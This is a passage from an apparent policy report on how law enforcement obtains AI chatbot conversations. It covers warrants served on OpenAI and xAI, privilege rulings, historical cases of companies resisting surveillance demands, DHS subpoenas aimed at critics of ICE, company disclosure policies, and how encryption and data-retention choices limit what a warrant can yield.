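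Prosecutors used those quotations to obtain a search warrant. According to the Congressional Research Service, they specified which user they meant by citing the Sherlock Holmes prompt, which they dated to about 18 April 2025, and ChatGPT's replies. The warrant covered all of April 2025 and required OpenAI to hand over anything that would identify the user, such as names, login credentials, IP addresses and records of past sessions. A court in Maine unsealed it that October. Brewster (2025) reported in the *Forbes* article *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant* that the agents also sought the user's other conversations and payment data.

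OpenAI responded with an Excel spreadsheet whose contents are not public. The government has arrested a suspect, but the arrest alone does not prove that the spreadsheet led agents to him. Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025) identifies the case as *U.S. v. Hoehner* and quotes Diggs, a former US Attorney, predicting "a lot more warrants" of this kind.

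The warrant worked like a reverse search but was unusually precise. Pfefferkorn, in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, considers a false match highly unlikely because the account had to contain one specific prompt and two specific, lengthy replies. The agents also had ample evidence connecting the writer to the forums. By contrast, a warrant for everyone who had searched for a burned building's address might identify party guests and a pizza courier as well as the arsonist. Investigators with only one phrase from a web-forum screenshot would have a weaker application than HSI did, because they would lack a date, long replies and a conversation linking the writer to an offence.

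Pfefferkorn reasons from the case that if OpenAI can find one account from the text of a chat, it can probably list every account that received the same prompt. Doing so would conflict with OpenAI's rule that a request must identify the account unambiguously.

#### The FBI warrant for Grok prompts

The FBI already suspected Simon Tuck of a long harassment campaign when it sought records of his account with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The target was the husband of a woman Tuck exercised with. According to an FBI affidavit described in Court Watch's *FBI Got Grok to Hand Over Prompts Used to Create Nonconsensual Porn*, Tuck had sent police to the couple's home with false emergency reports, accused the husband of child abuse in anonymous messages to his employer, and made shooting threats in the husband's name.

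In January 2026 the FBI obtained a warrant for Tuck's conversations with Grok and received the prompts behind about 200 pornographic videos of a woman who closely resembled the victim's wife. Agents also alleged that Tuck had used Grok to write a complaint that went to the victim's employer. The prompts therefore supported the claim that he was fixated on the woman, and they tied him to one of the acts of harassment.

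These details are known only because the affidavit is public. The warrant was still sealed in March, so outsiders could not check how long a period it covered or whether agents asked for conversations unrelated to the case. Pfefferkorn finds xAI's published policy more ambiguous than OpenAI's, and it does not make clear what the company insists on. It asks for "appropriate legal process" and lists a subpoena, a court order and a warrant as examples. Unlike OpenAI's policy, it does not specify that content requires a warrant.

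#### The contested warrant in *United States v. Kim*

Richard Kim, the former chief executive of Zero Edge, already faced charges of defrauding investors when prosecutors served OpenAI with a warrant for his ChatGPT prompts. Unlike most users, he learned of the demand in time to fight it. On 15 June 2026, his lawyers asked the court to cancel the warrant, arguing that it was too broad, covered the wrong dates and would expose his communications with them (Lee, 2026, *Former Goldman Sachs Casino Fraudster Moves to Quash OpenAI Subpoena Citing Privilege*). Judge Lorna Schofield told OpenAI not to respond until she had ruled.

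A week later she rejected the privilege challenge, according to *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* (Roth and Wexler, 2026). Her decision fits a consistent line of cases in which judges have refused to block Stored Communications Act (SCA) warrants in advance, even though some of the material might be privileged. Usually, after the seizure, a separate team of government lawyers or an outsider appointed by the judge removes privileged documents before the prosecutors read them. What OpenAI then gave the government in Kim's case, and whether prosecutors used it, is not public.

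#### Cases that began with a report from OpenAI

*They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, a *Washington Post* review (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026), describes a case in Palm Beach County, Florida, in which police had no suspect and no complaint before OpenAI contacted the FBI. Since March 2026, a ChatGPT user had repeatedly described plans to rape and murder his ex-girlfriend, including waiting by her car after volleyball practice. The FBI alerted local police in May, and officers identified the woman from the information it forwarded. They then learned that the user, Darren Zhou, had been sending her anonymous texts.

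Police charged Zhou with stalking and making electronic threats. They used the chats mainly to argue that the threats in the texts were credible. He pleaded guilty in August and received eight years' probation. The texts strengthened the case considerably because they were messages to a real person. With only the chats, a court might have had to decide whether he was planning or fantasising.

OpenAI also told the FBI about a man in Brazil who wrote that he wanted to hire someone to kill him and his eight-year-old son. The bureau passed this to the Brazilian authorities, who arrested him.

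### Chats that police found on a device

#### The Palisades fire

Just after midnight on 1 January 2025, a fire started on a hillside above Pacific Palisades in Los Angeles. Firefighters appeared to have put it out, but it smouldered in the roots of dense vegetation until 7 January, when high winds revived it as the Palisades Fire, which killed 12 people. Investigators came to suspect Jonathan Rinderknecht, who had been driving for Uber on the night the first fire started.

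*United States of America v. Jonathan Rinderknecht* (2025), a criminal complaint by an agent of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), relies mostly on evidence unrelated to a chatbot. It draws on hillside cameras, GPS readings from Rinderknecht's 911 calls, and Google's records of what he had watched on YouTube. AT&T and T-Mobile data indicated that no other phone on their networks was near the spot. Verizon no longer had its data for that night when the investigation began.

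Agents searched Rinderknecht's devices, and Bill Essayli, the top federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, said they found a ChatGPT image of a burning city on them. The complaint does not mention any demand to OpenAI. Its most important chatbot evidence comes from a three-minute screen recording on Rinderknecht's iPhone, which captured him calling 911 and asking ChatGPT whether a person is at fault if their cigarettes start a fire. ChatGPT answered yes and explained why.

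The ATF agent thought Rinderknecht asked the question to plant an innocent explanation, though a man who had carelessly dropped a cigarette might well ask it too. Two other facts support the agent's interpretation. Rinderknecht was recording his own screen during an emergency, and investigators had ruled out a cigarette because of the weather and how fast the fire grew. Without those facts, the chat would have supported the defence about as well as the prosecution.

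Prosecutors used older chats to argue motive. In July 2024, Rinderknecht asked ChatGPT for a painting of a burning forest, a fleeing crowd and rich people laughing behind a wall. Jurors at his first trial, in June 2026, heard that he had repeatedly requested such scenes and sworn at ChatGPT when it told him they were too violent, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Pushed Back on LA Fire Suspect's Vision of Burning City* (2026). An agent also testified that, shortly after investigators served a search warrant, Rinderknecht asked ChatGPT how to delete all his video messages from iCloud, according to *ATF agent testifies linking arson suspect to dark web and AI use* (Hayes, 2026).

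That jury deadlocked, with ten of the twelve jurors favouring acquittal. At the retrial, prosecutors put less emphasis on his resentment of the rich and focused on evidence that placed him where the fire began. They kept the cigarette question as part of an alleged alibi. On 20 November a second jury convicted him on both counts, according to Associated Press' *Federal jury convicts man of starting the deadly 2025 Palisades Fire* (2026). The judge will sentence him in March 2027. The one juror who had begun deliberations in favour of acquittal said that Rinderknecht's testimony was the strongest evidence against him. Because prosecutors organised the two cases differently, the change in verdict doesn't show how much the chats mattered, but prosecutors evidently did not need to centre their case on motive.

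#### The Missouri parking lot

Police obtained the ChatGPT messages of Ryan Schaefer, a Missouri State University student, without a warrant or a request to OpenAI because he let them search his phone. They suspected him of damaging 17 cars in a campus parking lot in August 2025, and he agreed to the search after they woke him the next month. In messages sent at about 3:47 a.m. on the night of the damage, he described smashing up several cars and asked whether anyone could know it was him. Officers arrested him based on those messages. He pleaded guilty to felony property damage, and a judge gave him five years' probation.

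### Privilege and *United States v. Heppner*

Once the government has a defendant's chats, the defendant may still argue that prosecutors cannot legally use them. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications that help a client get legal services from a lawyer. The work-product doctrine protects material prepared for litigation. Neither is a general right to privacy, so a user who asked a chatbot about a rash could not invoke them.

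Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, learned that federal prosecutors were investigating him for fraud and consulted Claude about possible defences. He typed in information from his lawyers, used Claude to prepare documents for his discussions with them, and later gave them the results. His lawyers had not asked him to do this. FBI agents got 31 documents recording the exchanges by searching his home under a warrant, as Jones Day describes, and not from Anthropic.

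In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled for the government at a hearing on 10 February 2026 and explained his reasons a week later (Rakoff, 2026). He held that attorney-client privilege did not cover Heppner's exchanges with Claude because Claude is not a lawyer, and he doubted that the exchanges were confidential. The National Association of Attorneys General's *AI Emerging Tech Brief* (2026) links that doubt to the possibility that chats will be disclosed in response to legal process or in disputes and litigation. Rakoff rejected the work-product claim because Heppner had acted without his lawyers' direction. A jury convicted Heppner of securities and wire fraud in May.

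#### The Michigan ruling

Also in February 2026, Sohyon Warner, who had no lawyer, won protection for the ChatGPT chats she used to prepare her filings in a Michigan discrimination suit against her former employer, Gilbarco. The defendants had demanded her prompts and the replies, but Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti held that they were work product, as Cleary Gottlieb's *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI* (2026) reports.

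The outcomes in Warner and Heppner are easier to reconcile than the courts' reasoning. Warner was a civil litigant representing herself, while Heppner was a criminal defendant with lawyers. But the federal civil rules protect material prepared for trial by a party as well as by the party's lawyer, so under that text it should not matter much who typed the prompts. A federal court in Colorado later took a similar view of another self-represented litigant's chats, although the opposing side had asked only which AI program the litigant used. In June, a New York state judge blocked a lender's subpoena to OpenAI for a self-represented defendant's prompts, uploads and outputs, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records*.

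Roth and Wexler, who teach law at Berkeley and Columbia, argue that Rakoff misread both doctrines. Courts have long extended attorney-client privilege to an accountant or interpreter whose help is "necessary, or at least highly useful" to the lawyer's advice, and the leading case treats an interpreter the client brings the same as one the lawyer chooses. The privilege might therefore cover a client's use of a chatbot to organise facts before meeting a lawyer. The federal criminal rules also limit the government's discovery of documents "made by the defendant".

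They acknowledge limits to their argument. The Fifth Circuit has held that a client's own materials cannot be work product, despite the wording of the rules. The discovery rule also does not stop agents from seizing a document under a warrant. And Heppner might have lost anyway, because he would have had to prove that he needed Claude's help to get legal advice. *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor* (Langan, Herrera and Nugent, 2026) defends Rakoff's result. As its title indicates, it treats the chatbot as a party to the conversation, which makes a prompt less like a private note.

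Roth and Wexler are more persuasive on confidentiality than on outcome. They point out that the law requires clients only to take reasonable steps to keep a communication secret, not to study the fine print of an online service. If a company's power to answer a subpoena were enough to destroy confidentiality, clients' emails to their lawyers would not be confidential either.

#### Proposals for an "AI privilege"

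OpenAI's Sam Altman has proposed a broader privilege, writing in June 2025 that talking to an AI "should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor". Supporters can argue that people already tell chatbots what they would tell a lawyer or doctor, often because they can't afford one. Congress or a state legislature could create such a privilege. Roth and Wexler note that a federal judge could too, after finding that it serves interests important enough to outweigh the loss of evidence.

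*Against an AI Privilege*, an essay by Ira Robbins that Roth and Wexler cite, argues that people use chatbots for so many purposes that courts could not sort protected conversations from the rest afterwards. A ChatGPT user may move from a tax question to a recipe in the same chat, whereas a lawyer's client has chosen to consult a lawyer. Roth and Wexler would keep evidence such as a suspect's prompts about concealing a killing available to prosecutors, and they add that people might run ordinary incriminating messages through a chatbot to make them secret.

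Altman's comparison also does not fit well with OpenAI's practice of scanning chats and reporting some users to the police. Only the client can waive attorney-client privilege, so a similar privilege for AI chats would need an exception for the company's reports. Such an exception is possible, since attorney-client privilege already excludes communications that further a crime or fraud.

A privilege would limit how prosecutors use chats more than whether the government gets them. As in Kim's case, a judge would probably let the warrant go ahead and deal with protected passages later, so someone would still read them. A rule about evidence would matter even less to an intelligence agency that never intends to go to trial.

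### Demands that remain out of sight

As of early December 2026, no National Security Letter, FISA order or Section 702 directive to an AI company appears to be public, and neither does a second reverse warrant based on a prompt. The Kim warrant became public in June, but it concerned a user whom prosecutors had already charged.

The lack of public records of such demands is weak evidence that none exist. In 2023 the Justice Department served Google with a warrant for the identities of hundreds of people who had searched for the Democratic and Republican party headquarters before someone planted pipe bombs there in January 2021. Google called the demand "grossly overbroad" and fought it in secret. The records became public only in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google's Secret Warrant Fight Over DOJ Pipe Bomb Probe Revealed* (2026). With the same delay, a similar warrant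 served on a chatbot company this year over users' prompts would become public in 2029.

Waldvogel and De Vynck found chatbot logs in only 12 court cases over two years. Those include civil disputes, such as a teenager's suit against social media companies, and cases in which police found the chats on phones. OpenAI alone disclosed content in response to 62 government requests in the second half of 2025. Some of those requests came from abroad or belong to ongoing investigations, but the gap is too wide for court files to show how often police read chats. Police and prosecutors do not have to present everything they collect, and they have little reason to present chats that contained nothing useful.

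The cases that surface therefore overrepresent users who wrote something incriminating. The records in these cases can also be incomplete. Public records in the Florida State University shooting include questions that the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, asked ChatGPT about when the student union was busiest, but eWEEK's *Florida AG’s OpenAI Probe Expands Beyond FSU Shooting Claims* noted that the available reporting lacked the chatbot's full replies. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether ChatGPT helped him, tried to refuse, or did both.

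## How companies have answered demands

No AI company is publicly known to have gone to court to block a government demand for a user's chats. OpenAI disclosed data in response to most of the content requests it received in late 2025. The best evidence of how refusing can harm a company, and what it can achieve, comes from older kinds of company: two email services, a small internet provider and a phone maker.

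### Yahoo and the warrantless directives

In 2007 the government ordered Yahoo to help it monitor, without warrants, certain customers it believed to be abroad. The orders were directives under the Protect America Act, the temporary law that preceded Section 702, and Yahoo refused to obey them. According to an ODNI chronology, the government asked the FISA Court on 21 November 2007 to compel the company, and the court did so on 25 April 2008.

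Yahoo argued that the directives violated its customers' Fourth Amendment rights. People ordinarily can't sue over someone else's rights, but the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, which heard the appeal, allowed Yahoo to do so because the act let a provider challenge the legality of a directive without limiting the grounds. This helps users, who can't object to a secret directive because they don't know about it.

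The judges rejected Yahoo's remaining arguments, that the Constitution required a warrant and that the surveillance was unreasonable even if it didn't. They compared the surveillance to drug tests for school athletes, which the Supreme Court had allowed without a warrant because their purpose went beyond ordinary policing. They held that the same reasoning covered foreign intelligence when the target was a foreign power or its agent abroad, and that warrants would slow urgent collection. The government withheld from Yahoo some of the classified procedures meant to protect the people under surveillance, according to the opinion, which appears in FindLaw's *In re* with the company's name blacked out.

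The FISA Court refused to suspend its order during Yahoo's appeal, and on 9 May 2008 the government asked it to hold Yahoo in contempt. By the time the appeal judges ruled, on 22 August, Yahoo had been complying for about three months. Ron Bell, Yahoo's general counsel when the papers became public, told reporters that the government had threatened fines of $250,000 a day, as PBS reported. According to a *Wall Street Journal* account quoted by Talking Biz News, the judge also threatened a fine but was less specific about the amount.

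With the court's permission, the government then showed other technology companies documents from the case Yahoo lost, to persuade them to hand over data, according to ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine*. The unnamed company that won in the FISA Court in 2022 argued instead that the statute didn't cover its service.

### Nicholas Merrill's gag order

Nicholas Merrill ran Calyx Internet Access, a small internet provider in New York. In early 2004 the FBI sent him a National Security Letter (NSL) demanding one customer's records and forbade him to tell anyone about it. At the time, the law did not mention a right to consult a lawyer or ask a judge to review the letter. Merrill did both, suing as "John Doe" with help from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU).

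In September 2004, Judge Victor Marrero of the federal court in Manhattan struck down the law. He found that it violated the Fourth Amendment by giving recipients no practical way to challenge a demand in court, and the First Amendment by permanently gagging them. Congress rewrote the law in 2006 while the government's appeal was pending. The FBI dropped its demand for the records later that year but kept the gag in place. In *Doe v. Mukasey* (2008), the Second Circuit held that the government must justify a gag in court if the recipient objects, and Congress wrote a similar procedure into law in 2015.

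Merrill could not identify himself as the plaintiff until 2010, and he could not publish the full list of records the FBI wanted until late 2015, after a second lawsuit. The FBI had interpreted its authority to include a customer's web-browsing history, online purchases and the IP addresses of people the customer had been in contact with. That went well beyond the short list in the statute, so the gag had hidden a legal dispute as well as the facts of one investigation.

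Merrill never gave the FBI the records. He succeeded where Yahoo failed partly because no judge had ordered him to comply, and the FBI withdrew the letter rather than defend it. But the gag lasted in some form for eleven years and prevented him from telling Congress about his own case while lawmakers debated the statute.

### Lavabit's encryption key

Lavabit was a Texas email service with about 410,000 accounts. Its users included Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked National Security Agency files in 2013. That June, a federal court in Virginia ordered Lavabit to let the FBI record, in real time, when one account sent and received messages and with whom, but not what the messages said. Lavabit used the same keys to encrypt its customers' connections. When its founder, Ladar Levison, resisted, the FBI got a warrant for those keys.

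Ladar Levison, who ran the encrypted email service Lavabit, objected that handing over its encryption keys would expose every customer's traffic to get at one person's. He offered to collect that person's data himself for $2,000 and deliver it at the end of the 60-day order. Prosecutors wanted the data in real time and promised that the FBI's equipment would discard other customers' data. Judge Claude Hilton accepted that assurance. Levison then handed over an 11-page printout of the keys in tiny type, which the government called illegible, and Hilton fined him $5,000 a day until he supplied a usable copy. Levison supplied one two days later and closed the service on 8 August 2013.

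The Fourth Circuit upheld the contempt finding in 2014 because Levison had not properly raised his main arguments in the trial court. It therefore did not decide whether the government can demand a key that decrypts every user's traffic. Levison had appeared at one hearing without a lawyer, a serious mistake for a company in a case this technical.

Shutting down Lavabit ended the FBI's live collection from it, but also cut off 410,000 accounts. Only a small company could consider shutting down. More than a tenth of the world's population uses OpenAI's services every week, according to Pfefferkorn, and its investors would not let it close to protect one user.

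### Apple and the San Bernardino iPhone

In December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife, Tashfeen Malik, killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. Investigators recovered Farook's county-owned work iPhone but did not know the passcode, and the phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses. Apple gave the FBI the data it held, including iCloud backups, the last from 19 October. On 16 February 2016 Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to write software that would disable the erase function and let the FBI try passcodes quickly by computer.

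The order relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders needed to exercise their other powers. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court had used it to make a phone company help install a device that recorded dialled numbers. Apple replied that the phone company had owned the line and already used such devices, whereas Apple would have to design a weaker operating system for a phone it no longer owned. It also argued that Congress had considered imposing such a duty but had never done so, and that forcing engineers to write code was compelled speech. The government stressed that it wanted help with one phone, that its owner had consented, and that Apple could keep the software on its premises and destroy it afterwards.

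A magistrate judge in Brooklyn rejected the government's reading of the All Writs Act on 29 February 2016, in a separate drug case. The day before the California hearing on the San Bernardino attacker's iPhone, prosecutors announced that an outside party had offered another way into the phone, and a week later they dropped the case. Apple paid no fine. The FBI paid the outside party a fee that its director, James Comey, suggested was more than $1 million.

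Apple had the money to fight, but it also had a stronger legal position than Yahoo or Lavabit because it did not possess what the FBI wanted. A chatbot company that stores readable chats couldn't use Apple's argument against an ordinary warrant for the Ohio suspect's account, but it might if a judge ordered it to build a tool to search every user's conversations for one phrase. Apple later faced a different demand in Britain, over encrypted backups.

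### Subpoenas to identify critics of immigration enforcement

Since 2025 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has tried to identify people who track or criticise Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the DHS agency that carries out deportations. It has often used administrative subpoenas, which an agency issues without a judge. These are the easiest demands for a company to refuse. Agencies can't use them to get content such as messages, and if a company ignores one, the agency can only drop it or ask a judge to enforce it (EFF, 2026).

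Frenkel and Isaac (2026) reported in *The New York Times* that Google, Meta, Reddit and Discord received hundreds of these subpoenas within a few months, and that government officials said all but Discord had complied with some of them. The table gives some of the cases that Trujillo (2026) collected for EFF in *A List of ICE Subpoenas to Tech Companies*.

| Issued | Company | Whom DHS wanted to identify or trace | Outcome |
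|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Google | International student who had attended a pro-Palestinian protest | Google disclosed data in May |
| September 2025 | Meta | Six accounts documenting immigration activity in Southern California | Users sued; DHS withdrew in November |
| September 2025 | Meta | MontCo Community Watch, which posted ICE sightings in Pennsylvania | User sued; DHS withdrew in January 2026 |
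| October 2025 | Google | Retired man who had emailed an official | User sued; DHS withdrew in February 2026 |
| Second half of 2025 | Reddit | 11 accounts critical of ICE | Reddit objected; DHS withdrew |
| March 2026 | PayPal and Venmo | Racial justice organisation in Minnesota | Company disclosed data 13 days later |
| April 2026 | Google | Ten YouTube accounts that had reported on a protest at a church | Google objected four days later |
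| April 2026 | T-Mobile | Georgia Fort, a Minnesota journalist, and others | Company disclosed data the same day |

Fort also had one of the ten YouTube accounts. Google contested DHS's demand for her details. Nine days after issuing that demand, DHS got data about her from her phone company without delay.

Users could challenge a demand for their data only if someone told them about it. Google had promised to warn users but gave the student no chance to object, according to EFF. It did warn the retired man, whom DHS targeted over an email asking an official to show "common sense and decency" towards an Afghan asylum seeker. DHS sent the subpoena four hours after the email. Two DHS agents and a police officer came to his house about two weeks after Google's warning, according to ACLU's *Department of Homeland Security Withdraws Subpoena Targeting Man Who Criticized Them* (2026).

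On 19 September 2025, Meta's staff told ICE that the agency lacked statutory authority to request data on the Pennsylvania accounts, according to documents that EFF obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. But two weeks later Meta told the account holder, a volunteer, that it would hand over the data unless it received proof of a court challenge within ten days. The volunteer had to find a lawyer in that time to raise an objection that Meta had already made privately to ICE.

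In every case in the table where a user sued, DHS withdrew the subpoena before a judge ruled on whether it was lawful. The Intercept (2025) reported that in one of the California cases, a magistrate judge had ordered Meta to hold the data in the meantime. Stephen Loney, an ACLU lawyer who represented some of the users, told the *Times* that withdrawing lets the department keep sending subpoenas with no ruling against it. Several of the subpoenas cited a customs statute about imported goods, and EFF says that no court has upheld using it this way.

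In 2017, Twitter itself objected when DHS used the same customs statute to seek the identity of @ALT_USCIS, an account that criticised immigration policy. Twitter sued on 6 April, arguing that the summons exceeded the agency's powers and violated the First Amendment, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Twitter v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*. DHS withdrew the summons the next day, whereas the Pennsylvania user waited three months for the same result.

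The government defends its demands by saying it must protect its officers. A Justice Department lawyer told the court in the Pennsylvania case that DHS may investigate threats to its officers and obstruction of their work. The threat is harder to see in an email asking for decency, but some of the posts do give DHS something to investigate. One X user published an address in a remark about the ICE officer who shot Renee Good, a protester in Minneapolis, though the user's lawyer called the post sarcastic and said the address was already circulating.

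#### The move to grand juries

In 2026 prosecutors began using grand jury subpoenas, which carry penalties for disobedience. In March, DHS withdrew its summons to Reddit for one user's identity after the user went to court, but within days Reddit received a grand jury subpoena for the same information. The X user who had posted the address had a similar experience. Such subpoenas are very hard to defeat. In Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Wants to Know Who on Reddit, X Criticizes ICE's Tactics* (2026), Bonnie Greenberg, who spent 37 years as a federal prosecutor, recalled only one attempt, which failed.

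The Reddit user lost in June, when Chief Judge James Boasberg of the federal court in Washington refused to cancel the subpoena or unseal the case, according to Civil Liberties Defense Center's *CLDC Responds to Federal Court Decision* (2026). EFF's advice to wait for a court order therefore works well against an agency's own subpoena but much less well against a prosecutor's.

Four anonymous users have since filed a class action with the ACLU over what prosecutors call "Investigation 18". *Feds trying to unmask ICE critics with grand jury* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the investigation has produced at least 35 grand jury subpoenas to platforms including Bluesky, X and Meta. ICE denies trying to suppress speech and says it investigates credible threats. One plaintiff had written "Burn ICE to the ground" after a shooting, according to ABC News' *ACLU seeks court order blocking Trump administration's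 efforts to unmask ICE critics* (2026). Judge Boasberg will hear arguments on 6 January 2027 about whether to halt the investigation.

None of the known DHS demands went to a chatbot company. But a chatbot account is tied to the same kinds of name, email and IP records, and a user who drafts protest leaflets with a chatbot could attract the same interest from DHS.

### What the written policies promise

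OpenAI has a detailed policy for government requests, and Anthropic sets out its principles in its periodic report. Google and Meta apply general rules to all kinds of accounts.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US demand for content | Warrant or equivalent | Report gives a warrant as an example | Warrant | Warrant |
| Notice to user | Before disclosure, with exceptions | Yes, with exceptions | Before disclosure, with exceptions | Before disclosure, with exceptions |
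| Vague or broad requests | Must specify account, records and period | Challenges or rejects them | Narrows them or objects | Does not process them |
| Emergencies | May disclose to prevent death or serious injury | Same | Same | Same |
| Foreign agencies | Some direct requests; otherwise a treaty or similar route | No rule in report | Some direct requests, if consistent with US law and international norms | May require a treaty request for content |

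xAI commits itself to less, because its policy doesn't insist on a warrant for content. X, which xAI bought in 2025, did warn some users about the ICE subpoenas, but that practice doesn't bind the chatbot business.

OpenAI may withhold notice even when the law doesn't forbid it, either in an emergency or when it thinks a warning would be counterproductive, for example because someone has hijacked the account. It promises to tell users later if a gag order expires. It may also warn a user about a preservation request, which could give the Ohio suspect time to hire a lawyer before the warrant arrives. The suspect couldn't delete the evidence on OpenAI's servers in the meantime, because the company would already have made a copy.

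OpenAI's Irish company has a stricter rule than its American one for non-content records, such as a user's name and IP address. The Irish company requires an order authorised by a judge before it gives Irish police any user data, while the American company gives these records to American police in response to a subpoena.

OpenAI's American company asks whether a foreign request would bind a local company in the country that sent it, and whether complying would be consistent with US law and international human rights norms. A government's request for data to find a dissident, for example, might be binding under local law but conflict with human rights norms. The company makes that judgement itself, and the policy provides no outside review.

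Some limits on disclosure are practical. OpenAI (2026) warns in its separate rules for private litigants that it may be unable to identify an account from a name, IP address or phone number alone. Investigators who had traced the web-forum screenshot to an IP address might have the same problem.

### Why a policy binds less than it seems

A gag order overrides a company's promise to notify users, so users who hear nothing can't tell whether there was no demand or a judge barred the company from disclosing one. A company can also break the promise without a gag order, as Google did with the student. A regulator could treat that as a deceptive practice, but the student had already lost the chance to object.

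A valid order also overrides a company's rules about which requests it will accept. If a judge issued a warrant for whoever typed a certain phrase, OpenAI could ask the judge to cancel or narrow it, but could not refuse to comply because of its rule that requests must identify the account. OpenAI searched by prompt in the 2025 Homeland Security case.

Companies can also change their policies. OpenAI's took effect in January 2026, and nothing in it prevents the company from replacing it. A user could type something in confidence under one version, and a weaker version could be in force when police ask for the chat. Where the Stored Communications Act applies, police would still need a warrant.

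Pfefferkorn replies that policies matter because agencies adapt to them. She thinks it important that OpenAI insisted on warrants while it still received very few demands, because police, courts and the public then knew what to expect. As a cautionary example, she cites geofence warrants, which grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants Google received in the United States after it began complying with them. She also sees a commercial reason to resist, since downloads of Claude surged after Anthropic refused to give way to the Defense Department in a dispute that partly concerned mass surveillance of Americans.

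The Grok case complicates Pfefferkorn's argument that company policy can set a norm. The FBI got a warrant although xAI's policy didn't require one, probably because prosecutors had been getting warrants for email since *Warshak*. But that practice became national because email companies refused to accept less even where the ruling didn't apply, which is good evidence for her view. The DHS cases suggest a limit to what company policy can do. After resistance from users and platforms made administrative subpoenas less useful, the government switched to a tool that companies find much harder to refuse.

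### Quiet compliance and quiet resistance

Outsiders usually learn of a demand because a company or user contested it, or because someone later disclosed it. The FISA Court's records of the Yahoo case stayed secret until Snowden's leaks prompted the company to ask for their release in 2013, and the last batch came out in 2016, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Directives to Yahoo*. For most of that time, the public could not have known that Yahoo had fought the surveillance, and might reasonably have assumed that it had cooperated voluntarily.

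Secrecy also hides smaller acts of resistance, such as Meta's letter to ICE. A company may persuade an agency to drop a request, or to narrow it from three years of data to three weeks, and never make this public. Compliance is even harder to see, because when a company discloses data without warning the user, the company has no reason to sue and the user doesn't know there is anything to challenge.

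The known cases can't show how often companies resist, and they probably overstate how often demands are improper. Reddit received 21 DHS subpoenas in the second half of 2025 and found most of them routine. According to EFF, it appears to be the only company that publishes a separate count of DHS subpoenas. Former officials and other experts estimate that the department issues thousands of administrative subpoenas a year, and possibly tens of thousands, to recipients of all kinds, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2026). Google reported 28,622 subpoenas in the first half of 2025 and Meta 14,520, but those totals combine demands from prosecutors, agencies and private litigants.

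## What encryption and data minimisation can keep out of reach

A company can hand over only data that it holds and can read, so engineers can sometimes keep a user's words out of reach of a lawful demand. End-to-end encryption can protect messages this way but not chatbot prompts, because the model has to process the prompt unencrypted. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the company's system for AI requests too demanding for a phone, and concludes for this reason that complete end-to-end encryption is not an option.

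Homomorphic encryption could in principle let a server work on a prompt without decrypting it. The server adds and multiplies encrypted numbers and gets an encrypted version of the right answer, which only the user can unlock. But the encrypted numbers are far larger than the originals, and each operation on them takes far more work. A large model already performs billions of operations for every word it writes. Anthropic's 2025 *Confidential Inference Paper* judged the technique not yet mature enough for the scale and speed that AI models need.

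Confidential computing decrypts text inside a sealed area of the hardware. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research laboratory, reports that this added less than 1% to the response time of a large model working on long inputs. Companies can also keep less data, let users hold the keys to their saved chats, or run the model on the user's own device.

### What the same warrant would yield

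Suppose the Ohio detectives serve a warrant for the suspect's chats and account records, like the one Homeland Security sent OpenAI in 2025. The suspect has started ten chats a day for three years and deleted none.

| Design | Chats the company could produce | Other data it could produce |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary storage, provider-held keys | About 11,000, plus uploads and memory | Name, payment details, IP addresses, login times |
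| Automatic deletion after 30 days | About 300, plus any memory drawn from older chats | The same |
| Zero-retention contract | None, unless the contract allows exceptions | The business customer's account and usage records |
| Saved chats under user-held keys | Scrambled text only | Account records, and the date and size of each saved chat |
| Confidential computing | None, if the design works | Account records, and possibly the fact that the suspect used the feature |
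| Model on the user's device | None | Whatever the app's maker logs, such as a download |

Under a zero-retention contract, an AI company agrees not to store a business customer's prompts and replies after answering them. The company's servers still handle readable text, so the protection depends on the company keeping its promise. A court can override that promise, as Judge Wang overrode OpenAI's deletion schedule in the *New York Times* litigation. The customer may also keep its own copy of the chats, and detectives could serve a warrant on the customer instead.

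Proton, a Swiss company known for encrypted email, encrypts saved conversations with its Lumo chatbot using keys that the user controls, according to Goodin (2026), in *Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike wants to do for AI what he did*. Proton can't open a saved chat, so a warrant for a suspect's old Lumo chats would produce only scrambled text. But its servers have to process each new prompt in readable form while the model is working, and a participant in a forum thread about Goodin's article criticised Proton for not using confidential computing to protect prompts at that stage. An order to capture new prompts as they arrived might therefore produce readable ones, though police would have to meet the stricter rules for interception. An old chat would also become readable on the server again if the suspect reopened it and asked a follow-up question.

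Running the model on a phone keeps the conversation from the company altogether, but phones have limited processing power. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* (2025), points out that cheap and expensive phones differ enormously in what they can process. SoftwareSeni's *Private Cloud Compute and the Trust Infrastructure Behind Apple's OS 27* reports that Apple's on-device model can take in about 4,000 tokens, or roughly 3,000 English words, while its most capable cloud model can take in 32,000 tokens. Someone who wanted help with a contract too long for the on-device model would have to send it to a server.

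### Retention in numbers

If a user has ten chats a day, a company that erases everything after 30 days exposes about 300 conversations, compared with about 11,000 for one that keeps three years of history.

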